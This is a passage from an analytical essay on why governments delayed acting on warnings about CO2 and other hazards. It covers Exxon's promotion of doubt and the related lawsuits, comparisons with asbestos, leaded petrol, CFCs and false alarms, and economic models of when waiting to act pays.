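On 23 June 1988 Hansen told the Senate's energy committee that he was 99% confident that the warming was not a chance fluctuation. He also attributed it to the greenhouse effect. His testimony, given during a very hot summer, made global warming a political issue in the United States. The next year companies and trade associations from the oil, coal, car and electricity industries formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions until it disbanded in 2002.

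According to an internal memo of 1988, Exxon's position would be to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. That was selective but not absurd in 1988, because by the estimates of Exxon's own scientists, Hansen was claiming to have detected the warming about a decade early. But those scientists had never told their managers that the warming might not come. The uncertainty in their projections averaged about 21%, close to the 16% in independent projections, and was too small to allow for the possibility of no human-caused warming.

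The gap between private and public statements widened as the evidence grew. In 1997 Lee Raymond, later ExxonMobil's chief executive, asked whether the Earth was really warming and recalled that "prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Black had told Exxon's management in 1977 to expect warming. In 1999 Raymond said that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. The company wrote in 2000 that there was not yet scientific confirmation that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming, and in 2004 it was still saying that scientific uncertainty limited any judgement of the human role. By then the IPCC had twice reported a human influence on the climate, and the date by which Exxon's scientists had expected warming to be detectable had arrived.

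Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of CO2 would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were "not that good". Exxon's 1982 projection had given a temperature difference of 1.3°C. The formula for eventual warming gives 1.2°C if climate sensitivity is 3°C.

ExxonMobil also funded others who expressed doubt, including the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank whose 2004 report claimed that scientists who expected cooling "had the upper hand" in the 1970s. Senator James Inhofe, who made a similar argument in 2003, had received $2.3 million in campaign contributions from oil and gas companies, including ExxonMobil, by the time Supran and colleagues wrote. The contributions may not have changed Inhofe's opinion, since companies also give to politicians who already agree with them.

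Some of the alleged contradictions are weaker than others. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that Exxon's internal documents and its scientists' papers overwhelmingly accepted human-caused warming, while most public communications by Mobil and ExxonMobil promoted doubt. But Mobil was a separate company until the two merged in 1999, so a Mobil advertisement from before then doesn't show Exxon contradicting what its own managers knew. The comparison is much stronger for statements by Exxon's own executives and by the merged company.

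### ExxonMobil's defence and the courts

ExxonMobil rejects the charge of deception. It responded to the 2015 reports by denying any inconsistency, according to Insurance Journal (2018). In 2019 the Massachusetts attorney general sued the company for misleading consumers and investors, and its legal defence relies on the right to take part in politics. The company argued that it had made the statements "to influence policymakers and the public on energy policy", and that the state could not compel it to advocate the state's own views on climate change (Climate Litigation Database, *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*). In 2022 the state's highest court let the case continue because the law Exxon relied on does not apply to suits by the attorney general. The court did not decide whether the statements were misleading.

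Exxon also won a case in December 2019, when a New York judge dismissed the state's suit accusing the company of defrauding investors by hiding the true cost of climate regulation (Stempel 2021). That case was about costs and investors, so the ruling does not settle whether Exxon misled the public about the science.

*New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports on court filings in the Massachusetts case that contain previously undisclosed papers about Exxon's internal deliberations. *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026), an article by a supporter of the lawsuits, describes a 1992 paper on drilling in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. The paper predicted a "much thinner ice sheet" and said offshore work would become easier and cheaper if the ice retreated as predicted. Evidently people at Exxon took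 warming seriously enough to study how it would affect the business. But a company can plan for an outcome without being certain of it, and the state's lawyers chose this paper from a much larger collection to help them obtain more documents.

The same filing includes testimony by Joseph Weissman, a scientist in Exxon's former programme to make fuel from algae. He called the statements in a press release about the programme "patently false" and said he had told the company so. His testimony concerns how Exxon advertised a remedy in recent years, so it adds little to the history of doubt about climate science.

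Other cases are advancing. *Connecticut Wins Major Ruling Against Exxon* (Center for Climate Integrity, 2025), published by a campaign group, reports that a Connecticut court rejected all of Exxon's motions to strike the state's consumer fraud claims in November 2025. A year later, an Oregon judge denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit in which Multnomah County (2026) seeks over $51 billion from fossil fuel companies and trade associations. At this stage, a judge generally considers whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, and the plaintiffs have not yet had to prove those allegations.

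The US Supreme Court may stop many of these cases without examining what the companies knew. In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), it agreed to decide whether federal law rules out state-law claims for harm from worldwide emissions, and it heard the case on 5 October 2026. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) counts more than two dozen similar claims that could depend on the ruling. A decision is expected by mid-2027, according to the law firm commentary *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* (Mondaq).

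### When the denial came

Most of the neglect of CO2 warnings happened before anyone organised a campaign against them, so organised denial cannot explain the delay before 1977. Ångström and Simpson rejected the theory because of what they believed about absorption, and Johnson's advisers asked for research because they thought that was what the evidence justified. Supran and colleagues point out that the main American oil trade association knew of possible warming by the 1950s and the coal industry by the 1960s. But scientists were discussing the same possibility openly, and the government heard about it from its own advisers.

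Exxon's silence may have mattered a little over the next eleven years. If the company had published Black's briefing in 1977, Carter would have learned almost nothing that wasn't already in Press's memo. But a warning from an oil company would have been unusually persuasive, because the company stood to lose by giving it, and Schlesinger would have found it harder to set aside.

Organised doubt is a much better explanation after 1988. Politicians were considering limits on emissions, the science was growing firmer, and companies with much to lose were paying to make it look weaker. Nobody can tell from the memos how many voters or legislators the companies persuaded, or how much sooner governments would have acted without the campaign. The campaign was also connected to the problem of diffuse benefits, because the companies that paid for it faced the immediate costs of limiting emissions.

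## Other hazards compared, including false alarms

The history of CO2 alone cannot show how much uncertain timing, diffuse benefits or gatekeeping contributed to delay. Comparing it with other hazards provides a partial test, because a factor that causes delay should be present where governments acted slowly and weak or absent where they acted fast.

### The Late Lessons reports

The European Environment Agency, which supplies environmental information to the European Union, has published two large collections of such histories. Harremoës, Gee and colleagues assembled the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), from fourteen case studies, including X-rays, asbestos and the ozone layer. They chose well-known hazards with enough evidence to judge how governments had behaved. According to the agency's *Introduction*, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific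 warning came, what authorities and others did about it, what that cost or saved, and what later decision-makers could learn.

The authors were specialists, and many had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had worked for years to reduce workers' exposure to it. The agency disclosed this. Such authors know the evidence well, but they are unlikely to conclude that people were right to neglect a warning.

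All fourteen cases were "false negatives", things that governments treated as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. The editors invited industry representatives to propose cases of needless precaution, but found none they considered suitable. They also left out climate change, to avoid controversy over the whole volume, according to the environmental campaigner Nick Meynen. The 1896 in the subtitle refers to the first reported injuries from radiation, not to Arrhenius's work on carbon dioxide and warming.

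For the second volume, published in 2013, the editors took advice on topics from several bodies, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, one of the doctors who had warned about asbestos (European Environment Agency, *Introduction*, 2013). They added leaded petrol, tobacco smoke, climate change and some contested risks, such as mobile phones, whose outcome nobody yet knew. Authors now had to answer seven questions, which covered where the first knowledge of a hazard came from and what arguments people used, according to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013).

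The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* draws on the first volume, published in 2001. Several of the lessons are about coping with ignorance by monitoring for a long time, expecting surprises, and comparing a technology with its alternatives before it spreads. Others are to listen to lay people, keep regulators independent of industry, act on "reasonable grounds for concern" without waiting for proof, and remove obstacles between disciplines, which is a remedy for gatekeeping. The preface to the first volume describes diffuse benefits as a problem for governments, and suggests that a lack of political will mattered more than a lack of trusted information.

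### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. Gee and Greenberg say in *Asbestos* that officials ignored the women inspectors' reports without ever refuting them. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry that a patient who had worked in a room with ten people said he was the only one still alive. The doctor added that factories were now taking more care with dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

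Strong evidence came in 1930 from two government inspectors who had examined 363 asbestos workers. They found scarring of the lungs, called asbestosis, in 66% of those employed for twenty years or more and in none of those employed for less than four. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the directors tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 researchers in South Africa traced 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer, and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. For some patients, the only contact had been playing on waste dumps as children. Britain banned asbestos completely in 1998.

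Here the uncertainty about timing came from the delay between exposure and disease. Lung cancer appeared 20–25 years after first exposure and mesothelioma after about 40, so a study in 1955 measured the effects of dust from the 1930s. The company could reply that it had cleaned up since then, and nobody could test that claim for another twenty years, when the company could make it again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". It resembles the delay in warming that Charney's group expected the ocean to cause.

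Deane was a laywoman, so gatekeeping may help explain the silence before 1930, but not the sixty years after, when the warnings came from the government's own medical inspector and a leading epidemiologist. The idea that the benefits of acting were too diffuse fits only partly, because the people most at risk were an identifiable group, often in one town. But they had little power and needed the work, and companies left the cost of illness to families and the health service.

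Asbestos was also useful for insulating boilers and theatres and lining brakes, and in 1967 the medical journal The Lancet wrote that it would be "ludicrous to outlaw" it in all circumstances. But substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, rather than in 1993.

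### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would settle on busy streets. The company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning within about a week, and another 35 showed severe symptoms.

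In May 1925 the Surgeon General called scientists and manufacturers to Washington to discuss leaded petrol. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that the meeting lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, said a factory might control its own conditions but asked how anyone could control the whole country. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, called it an "apparent gift of God".

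Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers for seven months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause disease and said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service let it lapse, and for forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research. Robert Kehoe, the industry's main scientist, found lead in workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that it was natural and fairly harmless. His critics pointed out that those workers breathed the same factory air. Officials had justified waiting by saying they needed more evidence, but then failed to fund the research, as also happened with CO2 in 1980–81.

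Gatekeeping explains little of what happened in 1925, because the people who gave the warning held senior posts at Yale, Harvard and Columbia. The harm was slow and spread thinly over millions of children, while a few companies stood to gain at once. Alcohol was an alternative to lead, but an expensive one. Midgley estimated that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. In 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised its "tremendous advantages", but after General Motors invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed.

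Independent scientists showed in the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly to protect catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to reduce other pollution. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, as a history from the Oxford Lead Symposium explains. The Environmental Protection Agency also set limits on health grounds, in case somebody invented a converter without platinum, and defended them successfully in court. Children's blood lead levels then fell quickly.

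### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. They were not poisonous and did not burn, and they were so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was the danger. CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

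Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can repeat it, so a small amount of CFC can destroy a great deal of ozone. The ozone layer absorbs the most energetic ultraviolet light (Rowland, 2006, *Stratospheric ozone depletion*), so losing part of it would cause more skin cancer.

Researchers were ready for the question of whether CFCs harmed the ozone layer, as the US government had already paid for a study of whether supersonic aircraft would damage it. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), from a Washington environmental institute, records that by December 1974 Molina and Rowland were calling for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. US regulators proposed one in 1977 and made it final in 1978. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* then lists a voluntary European limit in 1979, a United Nations working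 group in 1981 and a framework treaty in March 1985. Two months after the treaty, Farman's team reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. By 1990 they had agreed to stop making CFCs.

| Hazard | First warning | First strong evidence | Effective action |
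|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955–64 for cancer | Ban adopted in 1998 |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1922 | 1960s and 1970s for low doses | Phase-out from the 1970s |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1985–88 | US spray-can ban in 1978, treaty in 1987 |

Writers usually give four reasons for the speed of this response, and each looks different beside CO2.

About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made roughly a quarter, so governments could regulate CFCs where they were produced. Having few producers also makes it easier for an industry to organise against regulation, and the CFC makers did so until DuPont changed its position in 1986. By then DuPont expected to sell the replacements. CO2 comes from a vast number of furnaces and exhaust pipes, and an oil company in 1980 had no comparable product to sell instead of oil.

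CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, which could use other gases or a simple pump, but harder to replace in refrigerators. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, dropped much of the work around 1980 when new rules seemed unlikely, and took it up again in 1986. So the threat of regulation helped produce the substitutes, which also helped make regulation possible. In 1977 the world ran mainly on fossil fuels. Nuclear power could replace some of them in power stations, but solar power was expensive and nothing practical could replace oil in cars and aircraft. The availability of substitutes is the largest difference between the two cases, though governments could have narrowed it by paying for more research.

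The ozone hole, which people could see on a satellite map, mattered for the treaty. But the American spray-can ban came seven years before anyone reported the hole, so Brooks (2012), in *Sherwood Rowland*, goes too far in concluding from the thirteen-year wait that only a disaster spurs action. The US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984, and interest was fading. Then Farman's team found that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40% in a decade. No model had predicted this, and governments signed the treaty before scientists had firmly established that chlorine caused it. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credits the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". CO2 had produced no such shock by 1983, when the warming was still hard to tell from natural variation.

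Skin cancer is a personal threat, and nobody had argued that more ultraviolet light would be welcome. By contrast, Arrhenius and Callendar both welcomed a warmer climate, and in 1983 the Academy's farming expert expected little harm to American crops.

These advantages are not always enough. Leaded petrol had a single dominant seller, an alternative of sorts and a threat to children's health, yet it stayed on sale for half a century. One difference is that its makers had nothing to gain from the alternative. Another is that the United States had no environmental regulator in 1925, whereas by 1974 it had one that was already restricting lead. But having a regulator was not enough either, since the same agency advised against restricting coal in 1983.

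CFCs also warm the planet. In 1975 the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned that they would rival CO2 as a cause of climate change if their use kept growing, as IGSD's *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* recounts. The treaty therefore slowed global warming, though governments signed it to protect the ozone layer.

### How many alarms were false?

In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap left by the first. Their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, updated a count they had first published with a colleague in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation.

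A case counted as a false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", defined as 67–95%, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner checked each of the 88 cases against reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then journal articles, and found that four met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
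| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat, which also prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

Global warming and ozone loss are on the list because critics in the 1990s had dismissed them as scares, but both are classified as real risks. The other three false alarms were a corn disease in 1971, the sweetener saccharin, and the effect of irradiated food on consumers.

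Swine flu was the most expensive of the four. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one died. New strains had always led to epidemics. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, saying he would "gamble on the side of caution". British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers and saw only minor symptoms in four. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when reports of a rare nerve disease among them stopped the programme, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner consider the decision defensible on the evidence of the time. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, and the committee never properly discussed this cheaper precaution.

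Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". Critics have good grounds to dispute this, especially the definition of a false alarm. The scare over the MMR vaccine does not count because no government restricted the vaccine, yet it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and parents who believed it left their children unprotected. The 32 undecided cases do not count either, though some may turn out to be groundless. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. The share of false alarms is 5% if only the four that meet the definition count, 17% if the eleven unregulated alarms are added, and 53% if the undecided cases are too. The highest figure is certainly too high, because one of the unregulated alarms concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women.

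A further objection is that regulation can be excessive even when the risk is real. The American risk analyst John Graham argued that fear of nuclear accidents stopped reactor construction after 1979 and left the United States dependent on fossil fuel. Hansen and Tickner answer that reactor orders had collapsed several years earlier, mainly because of cost. They are right about the timing, but Graham is still right that a precaution against a small risk can make a larger one worse. Counting only the risks that did not exist would miss that mistake.

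### *The Limits to Growth*

Some warnings are hard to judge because people disagree about what was predicted. In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at MIT published *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. They used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In its standard run, output grew into the twenty-first century and then collapsed as resources became harder to extract. They wrote that if trends continued, growth would reach its limits "within the next one hundred years".

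Critics later mocked the book for predicting that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from a table showing how long known reserves would last if use kept growing. If reserves equal s years of current use and use grows at a rate g, they last

T = ln(1 + g × s) / g years.

The Limits to Growth listed 31 years of oil reserves at current use. With use growing 3.9% a year, they would last 20 years (T). The same table gave 50 years for reserves five times as large, to allow for expected discoveries. The table showed how growth affects a stock, much as the calculation of CO2 doubling times does, and did not forecast that oil would run out in 1992.

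Defenders of the book have made the opposite mistake. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard run well, and defenders took this as confirmation that collapse was coming. But in the standard run the world was still growing in 2000, so the match could not show whether the collapse would happen. When the analyst Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021, two scenarios fitted best, one ending in collapse and the other in a milder decline, though many headlines mentioned only the collapse.

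Economists rejected this kind of model early. In 1973 Nordhaus, who later wrote about emissions for the Academy, attacked a predecessor of the MIT model for having little basis in data. The objection was serious, though it could look like gatekeeping. The model had no prices, so scarcity could not lead anyone to save or replace a material.

### Which causes recur

| Case | Uncertain timing | Diffuse benefits | Gatekeeping | Response |
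|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2, to 1983 | Yes | Yes | Some | Research, no limits on fuel |
| Asbestos | Yes, because disease took decades | Partly | Likely before 1930, little later | Ban after a century |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes | Little in 1925 | Phase-out after about 50 years |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Little | First ban after 4 years, treaty after 13 |
| Swine flu | No, expected next winter | Partly, since they were widespread but immediate | No | Vaccination plan within two months |
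| *The Limits to Growth* | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No comparable policy |

The swine flu response supports the idea that uncertain timing causes delay, since officials acted fastest when they had a date. But governments restricted CFCs fairly quickly even though nobody knew when serious ozone loss would come and the benefits of preventing it were spread over the whole world. Uncertain timing and diffuse benefits may therefore cause long delays mainly when prevention is expensive for people who can resist it. Gatekeeping appears less often in these cases. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* does blame scientists who are too attached to conventional ideas, but insiders gave many of the warnings and governments still waited. The six cases suggest this pattern, but they differ in too many ways to establish it.

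### Why these cases do not give the odds

It is tempting to go from these histories to a new warning, about AI or anything else, and ask how closely it resembles the ones that proved right. The resemblance means little without knowing how many false warnings look the same. In terms of odds,

odds after seeing a feature = odds before × (share of true warnings with it / share of false warnings with it).

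Suppose one warning in ten is true, and industries deny the danger in 90% of true cases but only 60% of false ones. An industry's denial then raises the probability that a warning is true from 10% to about 14%. The Late Lessons volumes can help estimate how often industries deny the danger when a warning is true, but not when it is false, because their editors chose most of the cases knowing that harm had followed.

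The list of 88 cannot supply it either, because the list contains alarms that critics of regulation had already singled out, not a sample of all warnings. Hansen and Tickner compare four false alarms with the many harms in the two volumes and conclude that regulators worry too much about false alarms. But both lists were hand-picked, and one had to pass a much stricter test.

To estimate the odds, researchers would have to list warnings before anyone knew the outcome, such as every new hazard that a set of journals reported in 1975, and follow them all for decades. Even then, many would stay unresolved, as more than a third of the 88 did.

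## The economic case for waiting and its limits

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing a harm before anyone can tell whether the warning is true. Sometimes waiting is the best choice. Economists have worked out when waiting makes sense, which depends on facts about the hazard, such as how much damage becomes unavoidable in the meantime. People can often estimate these facts while the warning is still in doubt.

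### Why waiting can pay

A government that waits may learn that the danger is small and save the whole cost of prevention. If the danger is real, prevention may have become cheaper by then. In the meantime the money can pay for hospitals or earn interest.

*The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement* (Tol, 1998) examined a well-known version of this argument. Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds had calculated that the cheapest way to stabilise CO2 was to let emissions grow almost as usual for some decades and then cut them steeply. Power stations last a long time, so closing them early wastes money. Alternatives to fossil fuel get cheaper, and costs paid later count for less today. CO2 emitted early also has more time to leave the air. Tol pointed out that the long life of power stations and the falling cost of alternatives justify postponing the cuts but not the preparations,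 because somebody still has to develop the alternatives.

Critics answered that technology improves faster when people have to use it, and that delay ties the economy more closely to coal and oil. In Tol's own model, the cheapest plan still started with small but never zero cuts and increased them over time. However, the calculation assumes a single far-sighted planner who carries out the plan over generations. A government that takes office after decades of delay faces most of the cost, and it can relax the target instead of paying. Waiting is therefore safer when alternatives are improving anyway and when the people who postpone the cost will also have to pay it.

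### Harm and spending can both be irreversible

Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues irreplaceable things. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest, and the following example adapts its figures.

Suppose clearing a forest for farmland now is worth 200. If the owner waits, they will learn whether its plants and animals are valuable. Keeping the forest for ever is worth 320 in total if they are and 60 if they are not. Clearing it later is worth 140 in total either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, keeping the forest for ever is worth 190 on average, so clearing it now is better if those are the only two choices. But an owner who waits can keep a valuable forest and clear a worthless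 one, which is worth (320 + 140) / 2 = 230 on average. The option value of waiting is 30, the difference between 230 and the 200 from clearing now.

In this example, waiting means sparing the forest. With a pollutant that stays in the air for centuries, continuing to emit it is the irreversible step, so the same result is a reason to cut emissions early. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) note in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and simple, linear benefits. Other economists found exceptions when people can choose how much to do, but Narain and colleagues argue that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

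Money spent on prevention can be as hard to recover as environmental damage is to reverse. Pindyck (2006) compares the two problems in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*. If a long-lived pollutant proves worse than expected, nobody can quickly remove what has built up, whereas a government can relax rules that prove too strict. This is a reason to act early. But companies that have bought expensive equipment cannot get their money back if the pollutant proves mild, which is a reason to wait.

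Most of the climate models that Pindyck reviewed favoured cutting emissions slowly if they left out catastrophes. In one by Charles Kolstad, which covered two centuries, only the irreversibility of spending on emissions cuts mattered, because governments could always make up for too much CO2 by cutting emissions slightly more later. Models that included a catastrophe favoured faster cuts only if more CO2 made the catastrophe much more likely. The modellers had mostly assumed their catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence, and Pindyck concluded that the research did not settle whether to act or wait. The case for early action is stronger when the damage would outlast the equipment that prevents it, and when prevention reduces the chance of the worst outcome.

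### When waiting stops paying

Suppose prevention costs 2, now or later, and that without it there is a 0.2 probability of a harm of 20. Acting now costs 2. Never acting costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so prevention is worth buying. The government could also wait for research to show whether the danger is real, and pay only if it is. If a share q of the harm has become unavoidable by then, the expected cost of waiting is

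0.2 × (2 + 20q) = 0.4 + 4q.

Waiting is cheaper than acting now only if q is below 0.4. When q is zero, waiting saves 1.6 on average, because four times out of five the government never has to pay.

This calculation assumes that the research succeeds. If it fails, the government must still choose without an answer. For the values of q at which waiting could cost less than acting at once, its best choice is then to buy prevention late, at an expected cost of 2 + 4q. Given this risk of failure, waiting is better than acting at once only if the chance of getting an answer is greater than 2.5q.

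| Share of harm that becomes unavoidable (q) | Expected cost of waiting if research succeeds | Chance of an answer needed for waiting to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Any |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | More than 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | More than 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | More than 75% |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | Waiting at best ties |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | Waiting always loses |

If people learn the truth only when the harm arrives, it is too late to prevent any of it. Waiting then costs 4 on average, twice as much as acting now. Many harms fall between these extremes because they come in stages, and people can learn from the first damage that more is coming, as they did with the ozone hole. That warning is less useful when effects lag far behind their causes. By the time asbestos workers developed cancer, decades of further cases were already on the way.

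*Integrated Risk Analysis of Global Climate Change* (Shlyakhter, Valverde and Wilson, 1995) reports that decision analysts always ask what a government will do or expects to learn while it waits. A government with no answer gains nothing by postponing the decision. Officials failed this test when they let the research on leaded petrol lapse.

Governments can also take some precautions while they wait. Schelling wrote in *Climate Change* that the idea of taking no costly action until a danger is certain was almost unique to climate policy. In dealing with terrorism, inflation or vaccination, governments insure to some degree against uncertain dangers. He also rejected the opposite rule, that nothing may go ahead until somebody has proved it safe.

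Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, calculated how much to cut emissions early when the necessary limit on CO2 is uncertain. In their model, changing the energy system quickly costs more than changing it slowly. If everyone knew that CO2 had to stay below 550 parts per million, the cheapest plan reduced emissions by 3–7% by 2020. If the limit was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650, and nobody would know which until 2020, the cheapest plan reduced them by 9–14%. The average limit was the same, but the risk of an expensive late rush to meet the lowest limit outweighed the risk of having cut too much. In one case, if the limit became known in 2035 instead of 2020, the best reduction for 2020 rose from 14% to 21%.

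Delaying all emissions cuts from 1997 to 2020 added about 70% to the cost of staying below 450 parts per million if the energy system took 50 years to change, and about 30% if it took 20 years. For a limit of 550, the extra cost was 10% or less. The delay was therefore affordable if the limit was well above the current concentration, but expensive if the limit was close and the energy system changed slowly.

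### Losses in the distant future

Economists usually count a future loss as smaller than an equal loss today. One reason is that money invested now will have grown by then, and another is that future people will probably be richer. At a discount rate r, a loss of L in t years counts today as

L / (1 + r)ᵗ.

Pindyck shows how much the present value of a future benefit depends on the discount rate. A benefit of $100 in 50 years is worth $37 today at 2% and $14 at 4%. The same benefit in 100 years is worth $14 today at 2% and $2 at 4%.

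Suppose the harm of 20 in the earlier example would arrive in 50 years. At a 4% discount rate, it counts as 2.8 today, and a 0.2 probability of it counts as about 0.6. Spending 2 now would be a waste even if this were the last chance to prevent the harm. At 1%, the same risk counts as 2.4, so spending 2 to prevent it is worthwhile. Economists disagree about the right rate, partly because some think it wrong to give people's welfare less weight because they are born later.

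Uncertainty about the discount rate strengthens the case for preventing distant harm. Pindyck calculates that if the right rate is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, $100 in a century is worth either $100 or almost nothing today, or about $50 on average. A single rate of 0.7% would give the same value, well below the 5% average of the two rates.

Discounting favours delay most when the harm is generations away and money can make up for it. A harm ten years away keeps about two-thirds of its weight even at a 4% discount rate. The argument for investing instead also fails if the harm would destroy the investments or the people meant to benefit from them.

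### Small chances of extreme loss

To calculate an expected loss, an economist multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. Rare extremes usually add little. Suppose each step up in severity makes the loss ten times larger. If each step is also a hundred times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the total, and the economist can safely ignore the most extreme cases. But if each step is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

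In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) argued that climate change may be like the second case. Extreme outcomes have been rare, so we have little evidence of how likely they are. An estimate that allows for this ignorance has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get worse. Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that each further loss hurts more when people have less left. Under these conditions the expected loss can be infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, somebody has to put a value on avoiding the end of civilisation, and that value can then dominate the calculation.

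Weitzman averaged 22 studies and put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C at about 5%. After allowing for carbon that warming would release from thawing soils and elsewhere, he assumed a 5% chance that doubling CO2 would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude". They now look too high, since the modern range for climate sensitivity is 2–5°C, with at most a 10% chance that the true value lies above or below it.

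Weitzman listed about half a dozen other dangers that might be comparable to climate change, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He thought climate change was more serious than any of them, but admitted that this was perhaps little more than intuition. He gave detailed reasons only for asteroids and genetically modified crops, and did not examine runaway computers. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the chance of a very large asteroid impact close to zero.

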